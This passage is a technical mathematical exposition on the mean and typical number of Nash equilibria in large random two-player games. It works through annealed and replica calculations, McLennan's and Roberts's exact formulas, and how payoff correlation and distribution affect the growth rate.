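S_κ(ν) = 2 extr [ ½qq̂ − ½κR² + E − ½p + ln( U + V ) ],

U = Φ(ν/√q),

V = √( p / (qq̂ + κ²R²) ) · exp{ −ν²/(2q) + B²/(2A) } · Φ(−B/√A),

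A = q̂ + κ²R²/q,  B = E − κRν/q.

U comes from unused strategies and V from used ones. The factor of 2 appears because the two players contribute equally. The symbol "extr" means that the expression must be stationary in q, q̂, R, E and p. The stationary point need not be a maximum in every variable, because the partner variables run along the imaginary axis, and a maximum along that axis is a minimum along the real one.

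The separate term E fixes the average weight at one. Without it, requiring the expression to be stationary in E would set the average weight to zero. Berg's later formula for the quenched average includes this term, and so does Galla's annealed formula in *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games*. Galla's formula covers a wider class of games, in which each strategy's payoff falls as its own weight rises, and it reduces to Berg and Weigt's formula when that penalty is zero.

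### Solving it for independent payoffs

The total growth rate is the maximum of S_κ(ν) over ν. The formula is much simpler at this maximum. The steps below start from the published formula and extend the calculation by hand.

Suppose that we multiply all weights and payoffs by a number λ, so that q becomes λ²q, ν becomes λν, q̂ becomes q̂/λ² and E becomes E/λ. Every combination in U and V stays the same, and so does qq̂. The only part of the expression that changes is the separate term E. The expression is already stationary in all the order parameters, so its response to this rescaling can come only from the change in ν. Equating the two gives

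ν dS/dν = −2E.

At the top of the curve the slope is zero, so E = 0. The constraint on the total weight therefore does not lower S there. It only sets the scale of the weights, and S depends on ν and q only through the normalised payoff Λ = ν/√q.

For independent payoffs, κ = 0, all the terms with R disappear as well, which leaves

S = 2 extr [ ½qq̂ − ½p + ln( Φ(Λ) + √(p/(qq̂)) · ½exp(−Λ²/2) ) ].

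Setting the derivatives with respect to p and qq̂ to zero shows that both quantities equal V/(U + V), the share of the bracket that comes from used strategies. Since they are equal, the first two terms cancel and the square root is 1. The result is

S = 2 max over Λ of ln[ Φ(Λ) + ½exp(−Λ²/2) ].

The derivative of the bracket is exp(−Λ²/2) · (1/√(2π) − Λ/2), which is zero at Λ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. There the unused term is 0.788, the used term is 0.364, and they sum to 1.151. Hence

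S = 2 ln 1.151 ≈ 0.2816,  p = 0.364/1.151 ≈ 0.316.

The mean number of equilibria grows by a factor of about 1.33 each time both players gain one strategy. The equilibria that contribute most to this mean use just under a third of the strategies.

We can also see where the two terms come from without order parameters. By the binomial theorem, the N-th power of the bracket is a sum over support sizes k of

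C(N, k) · 2⁻ᵏ · exp(−kΛ²/2) · Φ(Λ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose one player's support. The factor 2⁻ᵏ is the probability that k weights with random signs are all positive. The exponential reflects how unlikely it is that k rows, whose payoffs would otherwise average zero, all reach the level ν. The last factor is the probability that all N − k unused rows have payoffs below ν. Each player contributes one such expression, which is why the bracket appears to the power 2N.

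Three other factors multiply to 1. The first is (2πq)^(−k/2), which comes from the probability density of the k used payoffs. The second is the area of the sphere formed by the k-dimensional weight vectors with self-overlap q, which is about (2πeq/p)^(k/2). The third is the determinant of one block, (p/e)^(k/2).

### Solving it for correlated payoffs

When κ is not zero, R stays in the formula. It is convenient to replace q̂ and R by

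D = √(qq̂ + κ²R²),  c = κR/D.

At the peak, where E = 0, the exponential in V becomes exp(−Λ²(1 − c²)/2) and the last factor becomes Φ(cΛ). The first two terms of the formula combine into

½qq̂ − ½κR² = ½D²M,  M = 1 − c²(1 + κ)/κ.

Setting the derivatives with respect to D and p to zero gives D²M = p. The terms outside the logarithm cancel again, and √p/D becomes √M. The result is

S = 2 extr over Λ and c of ln[ Φ(Λ) + √(1 − c²(1 + κ)/κ) · exp(−Λ²(1 − c²)/2) · Φ(cΛ) ].

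As before, p is the share of the bracket that comes from the second term. As κ goes to zero, c goes to zero in proportion to κ, so c²/κ vanishes and we recover the formula for independent payoffs.

In a zero-sum game (κ = −1), the square root is 1 for every c. The expression is stationary at Λ = 0 and c = −1, where the bracket is ½ + ½ = 1, so the growth rate is zero and half of the strategies are used. The zero growth rate is correct because a random zero-sum game has a single equilibrium. Counts of equilibria in ecosystems behave in the same way. According to *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, the counting approach generalises an earlier, simpler calculation that assumed a unique equilibrium.

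When both players have identical payoffs, κ = 1, the square root is √(1 − 2c²). Solving the two stationarity conditions numerically gives Λ ≈ 1.01, c ≈ 0.36 and S ≈ 0.362, which agrees with the value Berg and Weigt report. The table below adds two intermediate correlations, calculated from the same formula.

| κ | Λ | c | Unused term | Used term | S | Growth factor per extra strategy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
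| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.705 | 0.394 | 0.190 | 1.21 | 0.359 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.788 | 0.364 | 0.282 | 1.33 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.824 | 0.356 | 0.331 | 1.39 | 0.302 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.844 | 0.354 | 0.362 | 1.44 | 0.295 |

These are growth rates of the mean number of equilibria. The replica calculation gives slightly lower rates for a typical game.

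The low end of the payoff range, ν = 0, provides another check. The rescaling argument again gives E = 0, and the formula holds with Λ fixed at zero. The bracket is then ½ + ½√M, which is stationary at c = 0, where it equals 1. S_κ(0) is therefore zero for every κ. This agrees with Berg's observation that at ν = 0 the inequalities alone allow only one point in each player's set of mixed strategies. The exponentially many equilibria of a large random game have payoffs above zero, the average payoff of a strategy pair chosen without knowing the payoffs.

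### Why the number rises with the correlation

In the averaged integral, κ appears only in the factor exp(NκRˣRʸ). Increasing κ slightly therefore changes the growth rate by R² times the increase:

dS/dκ = R².

R is real at the stationary point, so the annealed growth rate never falls as κ rises. The table gives R² ≈ 0.50 at κ = −1, 0.13 at κ = 0 and 0.05 at κ = 1. A small increase in common interest therefore adds far more equilibria to a nearly zero-sum game than to one in which the players already agree about almost everything.

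The reason is a feedback between the players, which also accounts for the shift κRx in the payoff of a used row. Suppose that X plays row i with weight x. This adds x bᵢⱼ to the payoff that Y gets from column j, and Y's weight on that column changes by about R x bᵢⱼ in response. The change alters X's payoff from row i by

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · R x bᵢⱼ ≈ κRx,

because each of the N products aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ has mean κ/N. If κ is positive, Y moves towards columns that are also good for X when X plays row i, so using the row makes it more rewarding. If κ is negative, Y moves towards columns that punish it. A used row has to reach the common payoff level ν, and the feedback helps it to do so in the first case and gets in the way in the second.

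Berg attributes the rise to higher payoffs. As κ increases, so does the payoff ν at the dominant equilibria. The requirement that no strategy have a payoff above ν then becomes easier to satisfy, so more pairs of mixed strategies are equilibria. The table supports this explanation. Between κ = −1 and κ = 1, the used term falls from 0.50 to 0.35, which alone would reduce the number of equilibria, but the unused term rises from 0.50 to 0.84 and more than offsets the fall. The unused term rises because a randomly drawn strategy is less likely to beat a higher payoff.

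## Can the growth rate be proved?

The growth rate can be proved for independent Gaussian payoffs. McLennan derived an exact formula for the mean number of equilibria with given supports, and McLennan and Berg worked it out for two players. For large N, the mean number of equilibria has a growth rate of 0.2816, the same as in the annealed calculation.

McLennan's formula is the product of two expressions. The first is the expected number of fully mixed equilibria in the smaller game restricted to the chosen supports. In a fully mixed equilibrium, the players use every strategy available to them. The second is in effect the probability that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the other strategies are restored. With two players, both expressions take only a few steps to derive.

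These steps are easier if the payoffs have variance 1 and the probabilities sum to 1. The normalised payoff is then Λ = u/|y|, where |y| = √(Σⱼ yⱼ²) is the length of the vector y. Λ equals ν/√q in the earlier units.

### Equilibria that use every strategy

Take a game with k strategies per player and ask whether it has an equilibrium in which both players use all of them. Y's probabilities must give all k rows the same payoff u, so

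Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ = u  for every row i.

These equations have a single solution, up to an overall factor. We can rescale it into a set of positive probabilities exactly when all its components have the same sign. We don't need to check anything else on this side, because X has no unused row to switch to.

Now reverse the sign of every entry in column j of a. The new matrix is exactly as likely as the old one, because the payoff distribution is symmetric about zero. The solution stays the same except that yⱼ changes sign. All 2ᵏ sign patterns are therefore equally likely, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are acceptable, so Y has a valid strategy with probability 2/2ᵏ = 2^(1−k). X's strategy depends only on b, which is independent of a when κ = 0, and the same argument applies with rows in place of columns. The game therefore has a fully mixed equilibrium with probability

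2^(1−k) · 2^(1−k) = 2^(2−2k).

This is 1/4 for k = 2, 1/16 for k = 3 and about one in 262,000 for k = 10.

McLennan reached the same number by a longer argument that also works for more than two players. His *Supplement to “The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria”* (2005) explains the idea with polynomials. Finding the roots of a random polynomial is hard, but finding all the polynomials that have a given root is easy, so he fixes the root and integrates over roots instead of over polynomials. For a polynomial of degree n whose coefficients have suitably chosen variances, the mean number of real roots is √n.

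McLennan proves the general theorem in *The Expected Number of Real Roots of a Multihomogeneous System*. Applied to games, it gives the mean number of solutions to the indifference equations, whatever their signs. The solutions are spread evenly over all directions, and with two players and supports of equal size there is one on average. For each player, a fraction 2^(1−k) of directions have components that all share a sign, which again gives 2^(2−2k) for the two players together. With three or more players, the equations are no longer linear and can have many solutions. The mean then depends on the mean absolute determinant of a random matrix with blocks of zeros, which McLennan could evaluate in closed form only for two players.

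The same theorem gives the exact average of the determinant that causes so much trouble in the physicists' integral. A set of k linear equations in k + 1 unknowns has one solution up to scale, so McLennan's formula for the mean number of solutions must equal 1. Solving it for the determinant gives

mean |det| = 2^(k/2) Γ((k + 1)/2) / √π

for a k × k matrix of independent Gaussians with variance 1. Its growth for large k agrees with the circular law.

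### Surviving the unused strategies

Suppose we choose k rows and k columns of the N × N game as supports, and the k × k block has a fully mixed equilibrium. An unused row has payoff Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ against y. The row's entries lie outside the block, so they are independent of y, and the payoff is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation |y|. It falls below u with probability Φ(u/|y|) = Φ(Λ). The payoffs of all N − k unused rows fall below u with probability Φ(Λ)^(N−k), and the same holds for Y's unused columns with Y's own value of Λ.

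We still need the distribution of Λ. Let āⱼ be the average of the k payoffs in column j of the block, and split each row of the block into this average row and its deviation from it. For Gaussian entries, the average row is independent of the deviations. Since y gives all rows the same payoff, it gives each deviation a payoff of zero:

Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − āⱼ) yⱼ = 0  for every row i in the block.

These equations determine the direction of y without using the average row. The average row then determines the payoff, Λ = Σⱼ āⱼ yⱼ/|y|. The āⱼ are k independent Gaussians of variance 1/k, and the squares of their coefficients yⱼ/|y| add up to 1. Λ is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/k whatever the direction of y, including when all the yⱼ are positive.

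We can now put the pieces together. Let 𝒩ₖ be the number of equilibria with support size k. There are C(N, k) ways to choose each support, so

mean of 𝒩ₖ = C(N, k)² · 2^(2−2k) · Jₖ²,

Jₖ = √(k/2π) ∫ exp(−kΛ²/2) Φ(Λ)^(N−k) dΛ,

where the integral runs over all real Λ. Taking the two square roots outside the integrals gives a prefactor of k/(2^(2k−1) π). Roberts prints 2^(2k−2) in this formula, but the case k = 1 shows that this is a misprint. A cell of the table is a pure equilibrium if it is the best of N for X in its column and the best of N for Y in its row. This has probability 1/N², and there are N² cells, so the mean number is exactly 1. For k = 1 the integral without its prefactor is √(2π)/N, and the formula gives N² · (1/2π) · (2π/N²) = 1. The printed version would give 2.

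### Small games

For N = 2 the mean number of equilibria is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, which we can check by listing cases. Each column has a better row for X and each row has a better column for Y, which makes 16 equally likely patterns. Two of them have two pure equilibria and a mixed one, as in the identity game. In two others the best replies form a cycle, and the only equilibrium is mixed. The other twelve have only one equilibrium, which is pure. The mean is therefore (2 × 3 + 14 × 1)/16 = 1.25.

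For N = 3 there are nine pairs of supports of size 2. Each block has a mixed equilibrium with probability 1/4, and each player has one unused strategy, which is worse than the equilibrium payoff half the time. The mean is

1 + 9 · ¼ · ¼ + 1/16 = 1.625.

The sign argument and the probability of one half hold for any continuous payoff distribution that is symmetric about zero, not just the Gaussian. The probability is one half because reversing the sign of all of X's payoffs turns a failure into a success. The shape of the distribution first matters at N = 4. When the supports have size 2, each player has two unused strategies, both of which must yield less than the same Λ. Under Gaussian payoffs this happens with probability 0.304 instead of 1/4, since a high Λ makes both conditions more likely to hold. The mean number of equilibria for N = 4 is about 2.10.

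For N = 10, numerical integration of the formula gives these values:

| Support size k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of equilibria | 1.00 | 1.86 | 2.41 | 2.09 | 1.18 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The total is about 9.0, against 1,023 for the 10 × 10 identity game. Supports of three strategies are already the most common.

### The limit of large games

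To find the growth rate, write k = pN and use Stirling's approximation for the binomial coefficients. Each player then contributes a factor exp(N g), with

g(p, Λ) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) − p ln 2 − ½pΛ² + (1 − p) ln Φ(Λ).

Laplace's method evaluates integrals of such factors from the factors' largest value. Everything here is real and positive, so the method needs no complex paths, unlike the saddle-point step in the annealed calculation. The sum over k does not change the growth rate, because it has only N terms and so lies between its largest term and N times that term. The two players share p but have separate Λs. The conditions on the two Λs are identical, so both take the same value, and the growth rate is twice the maximum of g.

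If we hold Λ fixed and maximise g over p alone, the result is

ln[ Φ(Λ) + ½ exp(−Λ²/2) ],

which is the expression that the annealed calculation maximised. The maximum is therefore the same, at Λ = √(2/π) and p ≈ 0.3159, with a growth rate of 0.2816.

Roberts took Laplace's method one order further, including the curvature around the maximum. For N × N games, his result is

mean of 𝒩 ≈ 1.747 N^(−1/2) exp(0.2816 N).

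The power of N comes from four sources. The binomial coefficients contribute 1/N and the prefactor contributes N, so these cancel. Summing over the values of k near the maximum contributes √N, and each of the two integrals over Λ contributes 1/√N. At N = 100, Roberts found an exact mean of 2.982 × 10¹¹ and an approximate one of 2.978 × 10¹¹. The approximation is already usable at N = 10, where it gives 9.2 and the exact mean is 9.0.

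The curvature also gives the spread of support sizes. Roberts notes that the support fraction varies around its limit by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Working this out for square games gives a standard deviation of about 0.46√N strategies. Most equilibria pooled from many 100 × 100 games would have between 27 and 36 strategies in each support.

### Unequal numbers of strategies

The derivation barely changes if X has M rows and Y has N columns. C(N, k)² becomes C(M, k) C(N, k), and Φ has the exponent M − k in X's integral and N − k in Y's. If M and N grow in a fixed proportion, the mean still grows exponentially. Roberts found that, for a given total M + N, the growth is fastest when the game is square. He also found that at the maximum the two players' normalised payoffs always multiply to 2/π. The player with more strategies has the larger normalised payoff.

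The outcome is very different if M stays fixed while N grows. X's integral then tends to no limit other than a constant, so only Y's side matters. With many unused columns, Φ(Λ)^(N−k) is tiny unless Λ is about √(2 ln N), the size of the largest of N Gaussian numbers. Evaluating the integral near that point gives

C(N, k) Jₖ ≈ (4π ln N)^((k−1)/2) / √k,

with Jₖ now standing for Y's integral. This grows with k, so for very large N the supports that include all M rows contribute most. X has no unused strategies in that case, and the mean number of equilibria approaches

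(½√(π ln N))^(M−1) / √M.

This is a power of the logarithm of N. With three rows and a million columns, it is only about six. It is small because Y uses only columns that are best replies to some mixture of X's rows, and when there are few rows, almost none of a million random columns is a best reply to any mixture. Exponential growth therefore requires both players to have many strategies.

### Identical payoffs and Cauchy entries

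The proof for κ = 0 relies on the independence of a and b, so it does not cover games in which the players receive identical payoffs. Roberts proved an exact formula for that case by changing the payoff distribution to the Cauchy distribution, whose density is f(λ) = 1/(π(1 + λ²)). Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean and an infinite variance.

A weighted average of independent Cauchy numbers, with positive weights that sum to 1, has the same Cauchy distribution as each number. A row's payoff against y therefore has the same distribution whether Y mixes two columns or fifty. An unused strategy's payoff is below the equilibrium payoff λ with probability F(λ) = ½ + arctan(λ)/π, which does not depend on the length of y.

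Roberts also needed the probability that a k × k block has a fully mixed equilibrium with payoff λ, which he derived from his theorem on zero-sum games. He could use that theorem because a fully mixed equilibrium only has to satisfy the indifference equations, and replacing b with −b in these equations reverses the sign of Y's payoff but leaves x and y unchanged. A block with payoffs (a, a) therefore has a fully mixed equilibrium exactly when the zero-sum block (a, −a) does, and X's payoff is the same in both.

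For N × N games with identical Cauchy payoffs, the mean number of equilibria with support size k is

C(N, k)² · k ∫ F(λ)^(2N−k−1) F(−λ)^(k−1) f(λ) dλ.

Restricting the integral to a range of λ counts only the equilibria with payoffs in that range. Over the whole line, substituting t = F(λ) turns it into a standard integral, and the formula simplifies to

mean of 𝒩ₖ = C(N, k)² / C(2N − 1, k).

For N = 2, this gives an average of 4/3 pure and 1/3 mixed equilibria, or 1.67 in total, compared with 1.25 for independent payoffs. For N = 3, the total is 2.8, compared with 1.625.

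The large-N limit needs only elementary algebra. Increasing k by one multiplies the mean by approximately ((1 − p)/p)² · p/(2 − p). The most common support size is where this ratio equals 1, which means

2p² − 4p + 1 = 0,  p = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

Substituting this value gives a growth factor of (½ + 1/√2)² ≈ 1.2071² ≈ 1.457 each time both players gain a strategy, or a growth rate of 0.376. The complete approximation is 1.189 · 1.457ᴺ. It has no power of N in front because the players share one payoff, so there is one integral over payoffs instead of two. For N = 100, Roberts found an exact mean of 2.659 × 10¹⁶, compared with 2.657 × 10¹⁶ from the approximation.

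Reversing the sign of b also explains why common interests produce more equilibria. If the payoff distribution is symmetric about zero, the reversal turns a game with correlation κ into one with correlation −κ. Fully mixed equilibria of a k × k block are therefore exactly as common at κ as at −κ, and the difference in the number of equilibria comes entirely from the strategies outside the block. When the players have common interests, a block can give both of them high enough payoffs that neither gains by switching to an outside strategy. But when their interests are opposed, a block that gives X a high payoff gives Y a low one, and some unused column will almost certainly be better for Y.

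### How much does the payoff distribution matter?

We can compare Roberts's result with the annealed calculation for identical Gaussian payoffs. The fourth column gives the probability that a strategy drawn at random has a lower payoff than the most common equilibrium payoff.

| Payoffs | Growth rate | Support fraction | Random strategy pays less | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, Gaussian | 0.282 | 0.316 | 0.788 | Proof |
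| Identical, Gaussian | 0.362 | 0.295 | 0.844 | Annealed calculation |
| Identical, Cauchy | 0.376 | 0.293 | 0.854 | Proof |

The two distributions have very different tails, yet their support fractions are nearly equal and their growth rates differ by only 4 per cent. Roberts took such similarities as a reason for confidence that the qualitative pattern holds for random games in general. But the difference in growth rate persists in the limit of large N, and it changes the number of equilibria by a factor of about four at N = 100 and about two million at N = 1,000.

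Berg and Weigt claim, and Berg repeats, that only the first two moments matter. The Cauchy distribution shows that this claim requires a finite variance, or something close to it. It is not a counterexample, because it does not have finite first and second moments.

With other heavy-tailed distributions the exponential growth disappears altogether. Suppose that a and b are independent and all payoffs are positive, but so unequal that the largest entry in each column of a dwarfs the rest of the column, and the largest entry in each row of b dwarfs the rest of the row. Every row that X uses must then be X's best reply to one of the columns that Y uses, because any other row would earn almost nothing by comparison. Since the supports have equal size, X's best replies must match Y's k columns one-to-one with X's k rows, and Y's best replies must do the same in the other direction. Each pair of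 supports with this property gives one equilibrium. Each player's best replies form such a matching with probability k!/Nᵏ, so the mean number of equilibria is

Σₖ [ C(N, k) · k!/Nᵏ ]² ≈ ½√(πN).

At N = 100 this is about nine equilibria, compared with 300 billion for Gaussian payoffs. Ickstadt and colleagues cite McLennan and Berg for an exponential expected number of equilibria "under certain distributional assumptions", and the result therefore depends substantially on those assumptions.

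### What is still unproved

The exact results cover the mean number of equilibria for Gaussian payoffs at κ = 0 and for Cauchy payoffs at κ = 1. Physicists have calculated the annealed growth rates at other correlations, including 0.362 for identical Gaussian payoffs, but these rates have not been proved.

Most of the proof would carry over to these cases. The entries that decide whether X's unused rows are better lie in different positions from those that decide the same for Y's unused columns, so the two sets are independent at any κ. Roberts proves his lemma on unused strategies for Cauchy payoffs with general correlations and notes that a Gaussian version holds for normalised payoffs. The argument for the k × k block does not carry over. When κ is not zero, reversing the signs in a column of a but not in b would change the sign of the correlation in that column. Reversing them in b as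 well changes X's strategy too, so the two players' sign patterns are no longer independent. The probability of a fully mixed equilibrium depends on κ, and in 2 × 2 games it is 1/4 for independent payoffs and 1/3 for identical or opposite ones. Changing the distribution at κ = 0 causes a similar problem, since Roberts found no Cauchy counterpart to the Gaussian formula for the block.

The exact mean gives a rigorous upper bound on the number of equilibria in a typical game. Because this number is never negative, it exceeds its mean by a factor of exp(εN) with probability at most exp(−εN). For any fixed ε above zero, almost every large game with independent Gaussian payoffs therefore has fewer than exp((0.2816 + ε)N) equilibria. The mean alone doesn't give a matching lower bound, because rare games with unusually many equilibria can dominate it.

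## Does the average number describe a typical game?

The average number of equilibria appears to describe a typical game, at least for growth rates. When the two players have identical payoffs, Berg's replica calculation gives a typical growth rate only about 1 per cent below that of the average. But this calculation is not a proof, and a difference this small cannot be detected in games small enough to enumerate.

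### How rare games raise the mean

The made-up example from the opening section extends to any N. Suppose almost every game has e^(0.1N) equilibria, but a fraction e^(−0.2N) of games have e^(0.4N). These rare games raise the growth rate of the mean from 0.1 to 0.2. Rare games dominate the mean whenever their extra growth rate (here 0.3) is larger than the rate at which their probability falls (here 0.2). If we sampled 100 games at N = 100 and enumerated their equilibria, we would almost certainly find none of the rare games.

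Other powers of 𝒩 give the rare games more or less weight. The mean of 𝒩ⁿ grows at a rate of 0.1n or 0.4n − 0.2, whichever is larger. Dividing by n makes these rates comparable:

| Power n | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate divided by n | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Small powers recover the typical rate, which is why the replica method takes n to zero. The example also shows how the method can fail. For every positive whole number n, the mean of 𝒩ⁿ grows at the rate 0.4n − 0.2. Extending this formula to n = 0 would give a mean of e^(−0.2N) for 𝒩⁰, but that mean has to be 1.

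The games with very unequal payoffs from the previous section are a real example, because their equilibria depend only on the best replies to pure strategies. If we draw an arrow from each row to Y's best reply and from each column to X's best reply, the arrows eventually lead into closed cycles. Each non-empty set of cycles supports exactly one equilibrium, so a game with C cycles has 2ᶜ − 1 equilibria.

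Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) proved in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that the mean number of cycles is about ½ ln N when payoffs are independent. The average of ln 𝒩 is then about ½ ln 2 · ln N, so a typical game has around N^0.35 equilibria, while the mean number of equilibria, ½√(πN), grows like N^0.5. For a million strategies per player, their formula gives an average of about 7.2 cycles, which corresponds to roughly 150 equilibria, but the mean number of equilibria is 886. Most of this mean comes from games with about twice the usual number of cycles.

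### What the mean does guarantee

Write m for the mean of 𝒩. The logarithm satisfies ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Setting z = 𝒩/m and averaging both sides over games gives

mean of ln 𝒩 − ln m ≤ 0.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithm of the number of equilibria is at most the logarithm of the average number. Every game has at least one equilibrium, so the logarithm is always defined and never negative. The quenched growth rate therefore lies between zero and the annealed growth rate.

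The earlier upper bound for typical games at κ = 0 follows from Markov's inequality. Let m be the mean number of equilibria. If a fraction f of games have at least t·m equilibria, those games contribute at least f·t·m to the mean, so f is at most 1/t. For example, at most one game in a million can have more than a million times the mean number. A factor of a million adds 13.8/N to the growth rate, which is 0.138 at N = 100 and 0.014 at N = 1,000.

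The same argument applies to any subset of the equilibria. For independent Gaussian payoffs, the exact formula for the mean gives the growth rate at each support fraction p. The rate is positive at its peak near p = 0.316, falls to zero at about p = 0.65 and is negative beyond that. The mean number of equilibria with support fractions above this value therefore shrinks exponentially as the game grows, and almost every large game has none. This result for typical games is rigorous and does not require the replica method.

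### The replica calculation

Berg starts from the fact that 𝒩ⁿ counts ordered lists of n equilibria of the same game, with repetition allowed. For whole n, we can therefore write it as a product of n counting integrals, one for each copy (or replica) of the strategies. The copies are independent for fixed payoffs, but averaging over the payoffs couples them because their equilibrium conditions all involve the same random payoff matrices.

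For independent payoffs, the average over X's matrix gives

exp{ −½ Σ_αβ qʸ(α, β) Σᵢ x̂ᵢ(α) x̂ᵢ(β) },  qʸ(α, β) = (1/N) Σⱼ yⱼ(α) yⱼ(β),

where α and β run over the n copies. The average over Y's matrix gives the same expression with the players exchanged. In the annealed calculation, each player had a single self-overlap q. The replica calculation has an n × n table of overlaps, which records how similar each pair of equilibria is. When κ is not zero, the response R also becomes a table.

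The next step is to choose a form for these tables, since nobody can take n to zero in a general n × n matrix. Berg makes the simplest choice, the replica-symmetric one. Every copy has the same self-overlap q, and every pair of different copies has the same mutual overlap q₀. For a single row, the exponent then splits into two parts:

Σ_αβ q(α, β) x̂(α) x̂(β) = (q − q₀) Σ_α x̂(α)² + q₀ (Σ_α x̂(α))².

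Only the last term still couples the copies. A Gaussian identity removes it: exp(−½q₀s²) is the mean of exp(ı√q₀ h s) over a standard normal variable h. For a given value of h, the copies are independent and make identical contributions. Berg treats the coupling between the weights in the same way, using another normal variable g. Each row then contributes the mean of Lⁿ over g and h, where L is the integral for one copy. As n goes to zero,

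ln(mean of Lⁿ) ≈ n · (mean of ln L).

This step moves the logarithm inside the average. At κ = 0 the result is

S(ν) = 2 extr [ ½qq̂ + ½q₀q̂₀ + E − ½p + mean of ln L(g, h) ],

L = Φ(z) + √( p / ((q − q₀)(q̂ + q̂₀)) ) · exp((w² − z²)/2) · Φ(−w),

z = (ν − √q₀ h)/√(q − q₀),  w = (E − √q̂₀ g)/√(q̂ + q̂₀).

The first term in L again describes an unused strategy, and the second describes a used one. Setting q₀ and q̂₀ to zero recovers the annealed formula. For other correlations, the expression also contains the mutual response R₀, and g and h are correlated.

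Part of a row's payoff, √q₀ h, is the same in all equilibria of a game because the opponent's strategies in those equilibria overlap. The rest, with variance q − q₀, differs from one equilibrium to the next. A given game fixes h for each of its rows, so averaging ln L over h describes one large game, in which all values of h occur in their usual proportions. An annealed average also includes games in which those proportions are unusual.

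### The size of the gap

Berg's numerical solution gives a quenched growth rate of 0.358 for identical payoffs (κ = 1), compared with the annealed rate of 0.362. At κ = −1 both rates are zero. Berg and Weigt report that, for all κ, the two calculations differ by at most 3 per cent in the entropy and 10 per cent in the order parameters. The annealed method is therefore better at estimating how many equilibria there are than at describing them.

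At κ = 1, the difference of 0.004 makes the mean about 1.5 times the typical number at N = 100 and about 55 times at N = 1,000.

For independent payoffs, we can estimate the gap by hand and see which games cause it. Let hᵢ be the sum of the payoffs in row i, a standard normal number because each of the N entries has variance 1/N. It is the payoff that row i would earn if Y gave every column a weight of 1. Against Y's actual strategy, the row earns

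Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (yⱼ − 1).

For a fixed y, the last sum has variance q − 1. At the dominant equilibria, q is π/(2p), or about 5, so roughly a fifth of the variance in a row's payoff comes from hᵢ, which is the same at every equilibrium of the game. To this accuracy, hᵢ is the h of the replica calculation and q₀ is 1.

Now repeat the annealed calculation with the row sums of a and the column sums of b held fixed. A higher row sum makes it more likely that the row beats ν if it is unused, which would destroy the equilibrium, but also makes it easier for the row to reach ν if it is used. At the peak of the growth rate, these effects cancel to first order. The next order changes the expected number of equilibria by a factor of

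exp{ −(p/2q) Σ (h² − 1) },

where the sum covers all 2N row and column sums, and p/2q is about 0.032. Games whose strategies have unusually similar average payoffs therefore have more equilibria. In a typical game, the exponent is small compared with N, because h² averages 1. But the mean of the factor over all games is about e^(0.002N). The typical growth rate should therefore be about 0.002 below the annealed one, or 0.280 instead of 0.2816. Expanding Berg's formula for small q₀/q gives the same correction.

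The games that dominate the mean are only slightly unusual, with row and column sums whose variance is about 6 per cent below normal. They make up a fraction of roughly e^(−0.002N) of all games and have about e^(0.004N) times as many equilibria as a typical game. Such games are not rare at N = 18, but at N = 10,000 they make up about one game in 500 million.

The two averages coincide in some related problems. The Thouless–Anderson–Palmer (TAP) equations determine the average direction of each spin in a spin glass. According to *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions* (2023), the annealed and quenched counts of their solutions agree above a certain free energy, where most solutions lie. Spins can point either way, so two unrelated solutions can have zero overlap. In games, the two averages differ because strategy weights are never negative and average 1, which gives even unrelated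 strategies an overlap of about 1.

### Is the replica-symmetric choice consistent?

Replica symmetry is the assumption that all pairs of equilibria of a large game are about equally similar. Equilibria could instead form clusters, where two in the same cluster overlap more than two in different clusters. The clusters could themselves form larger clusters. The calculation would then need the hierarchy of overlaps that Giorgio Parisi introduced for spin glasses, instead of a single mutual overlap q₀. The growth rate would also change, but the annealed value would remain an upper bound.

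Berg tested the assumption at κ = 0 by letting the overlaps between different pairs of copies vary slightly and expanding the exponent to second order. If some such variation could make the saddle point unstable, the symmetric solution would be wrong. Three averages over g and h determine the outcome:

A = mean of (∂² ln L/∂E²)²,  B = mean of (∂² ln L/∂ν²)²,  C = mean of (∂² ln L/∂E∂ν)².

The derivative in A is the variance of a row's weight among the equilibria of one game. For C below 1, the solution is locally stable if

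AB < (1 − C)².

Berg found that this condition holds for payoff levels ν above 0.67. The most numerous equilibria have a payoff level of about 1.8, well inside the stable range. As a rough check, inserting the annealed values at the peak gives about 0.06 for the left side and about 0.76 for the right, so the condition holds by a wide margin. Berg also found no instability at the higher payoffs examined, but did not rule one out at still higher payoffs.

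This test covers only small changes in the overlaps, so it cannot exclude a quite different, clustered solution elsewhere. It also covers only independent payoffs, because when κ is not zero, fluctuations in the overlaps mix with fluctuations in the responses and the standard analysis no longer applies. Berg and Engel's earlier results put zero-sum games exactly at the edge of stability. From these two cases, Berg speculates that replica symmetry holds for typical equilibria at every κ, but notes that it could fail for other payoff distributions, presumably ones with a large κ or with correlations between different entries. The value of 0.358 for identical payoffs therefore depends on an assumption that nobody has tested at that correlation.

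### Enumerating the equilibria of small games

Berg and Weigt enumerated all the equilibria of games with N = 18, averaged over 100 games at each correlation, and compared the results with the annealed curve. Berg tested the quenched curve against enumerations for games of the same size. Each player's best-reply inequalities define a many-sided solid, or polytope, and every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game corresponds to a matching pair of corners. The program lists the corners and finds the matching pairs, so it does not have to check all nine billion pairs of supports.

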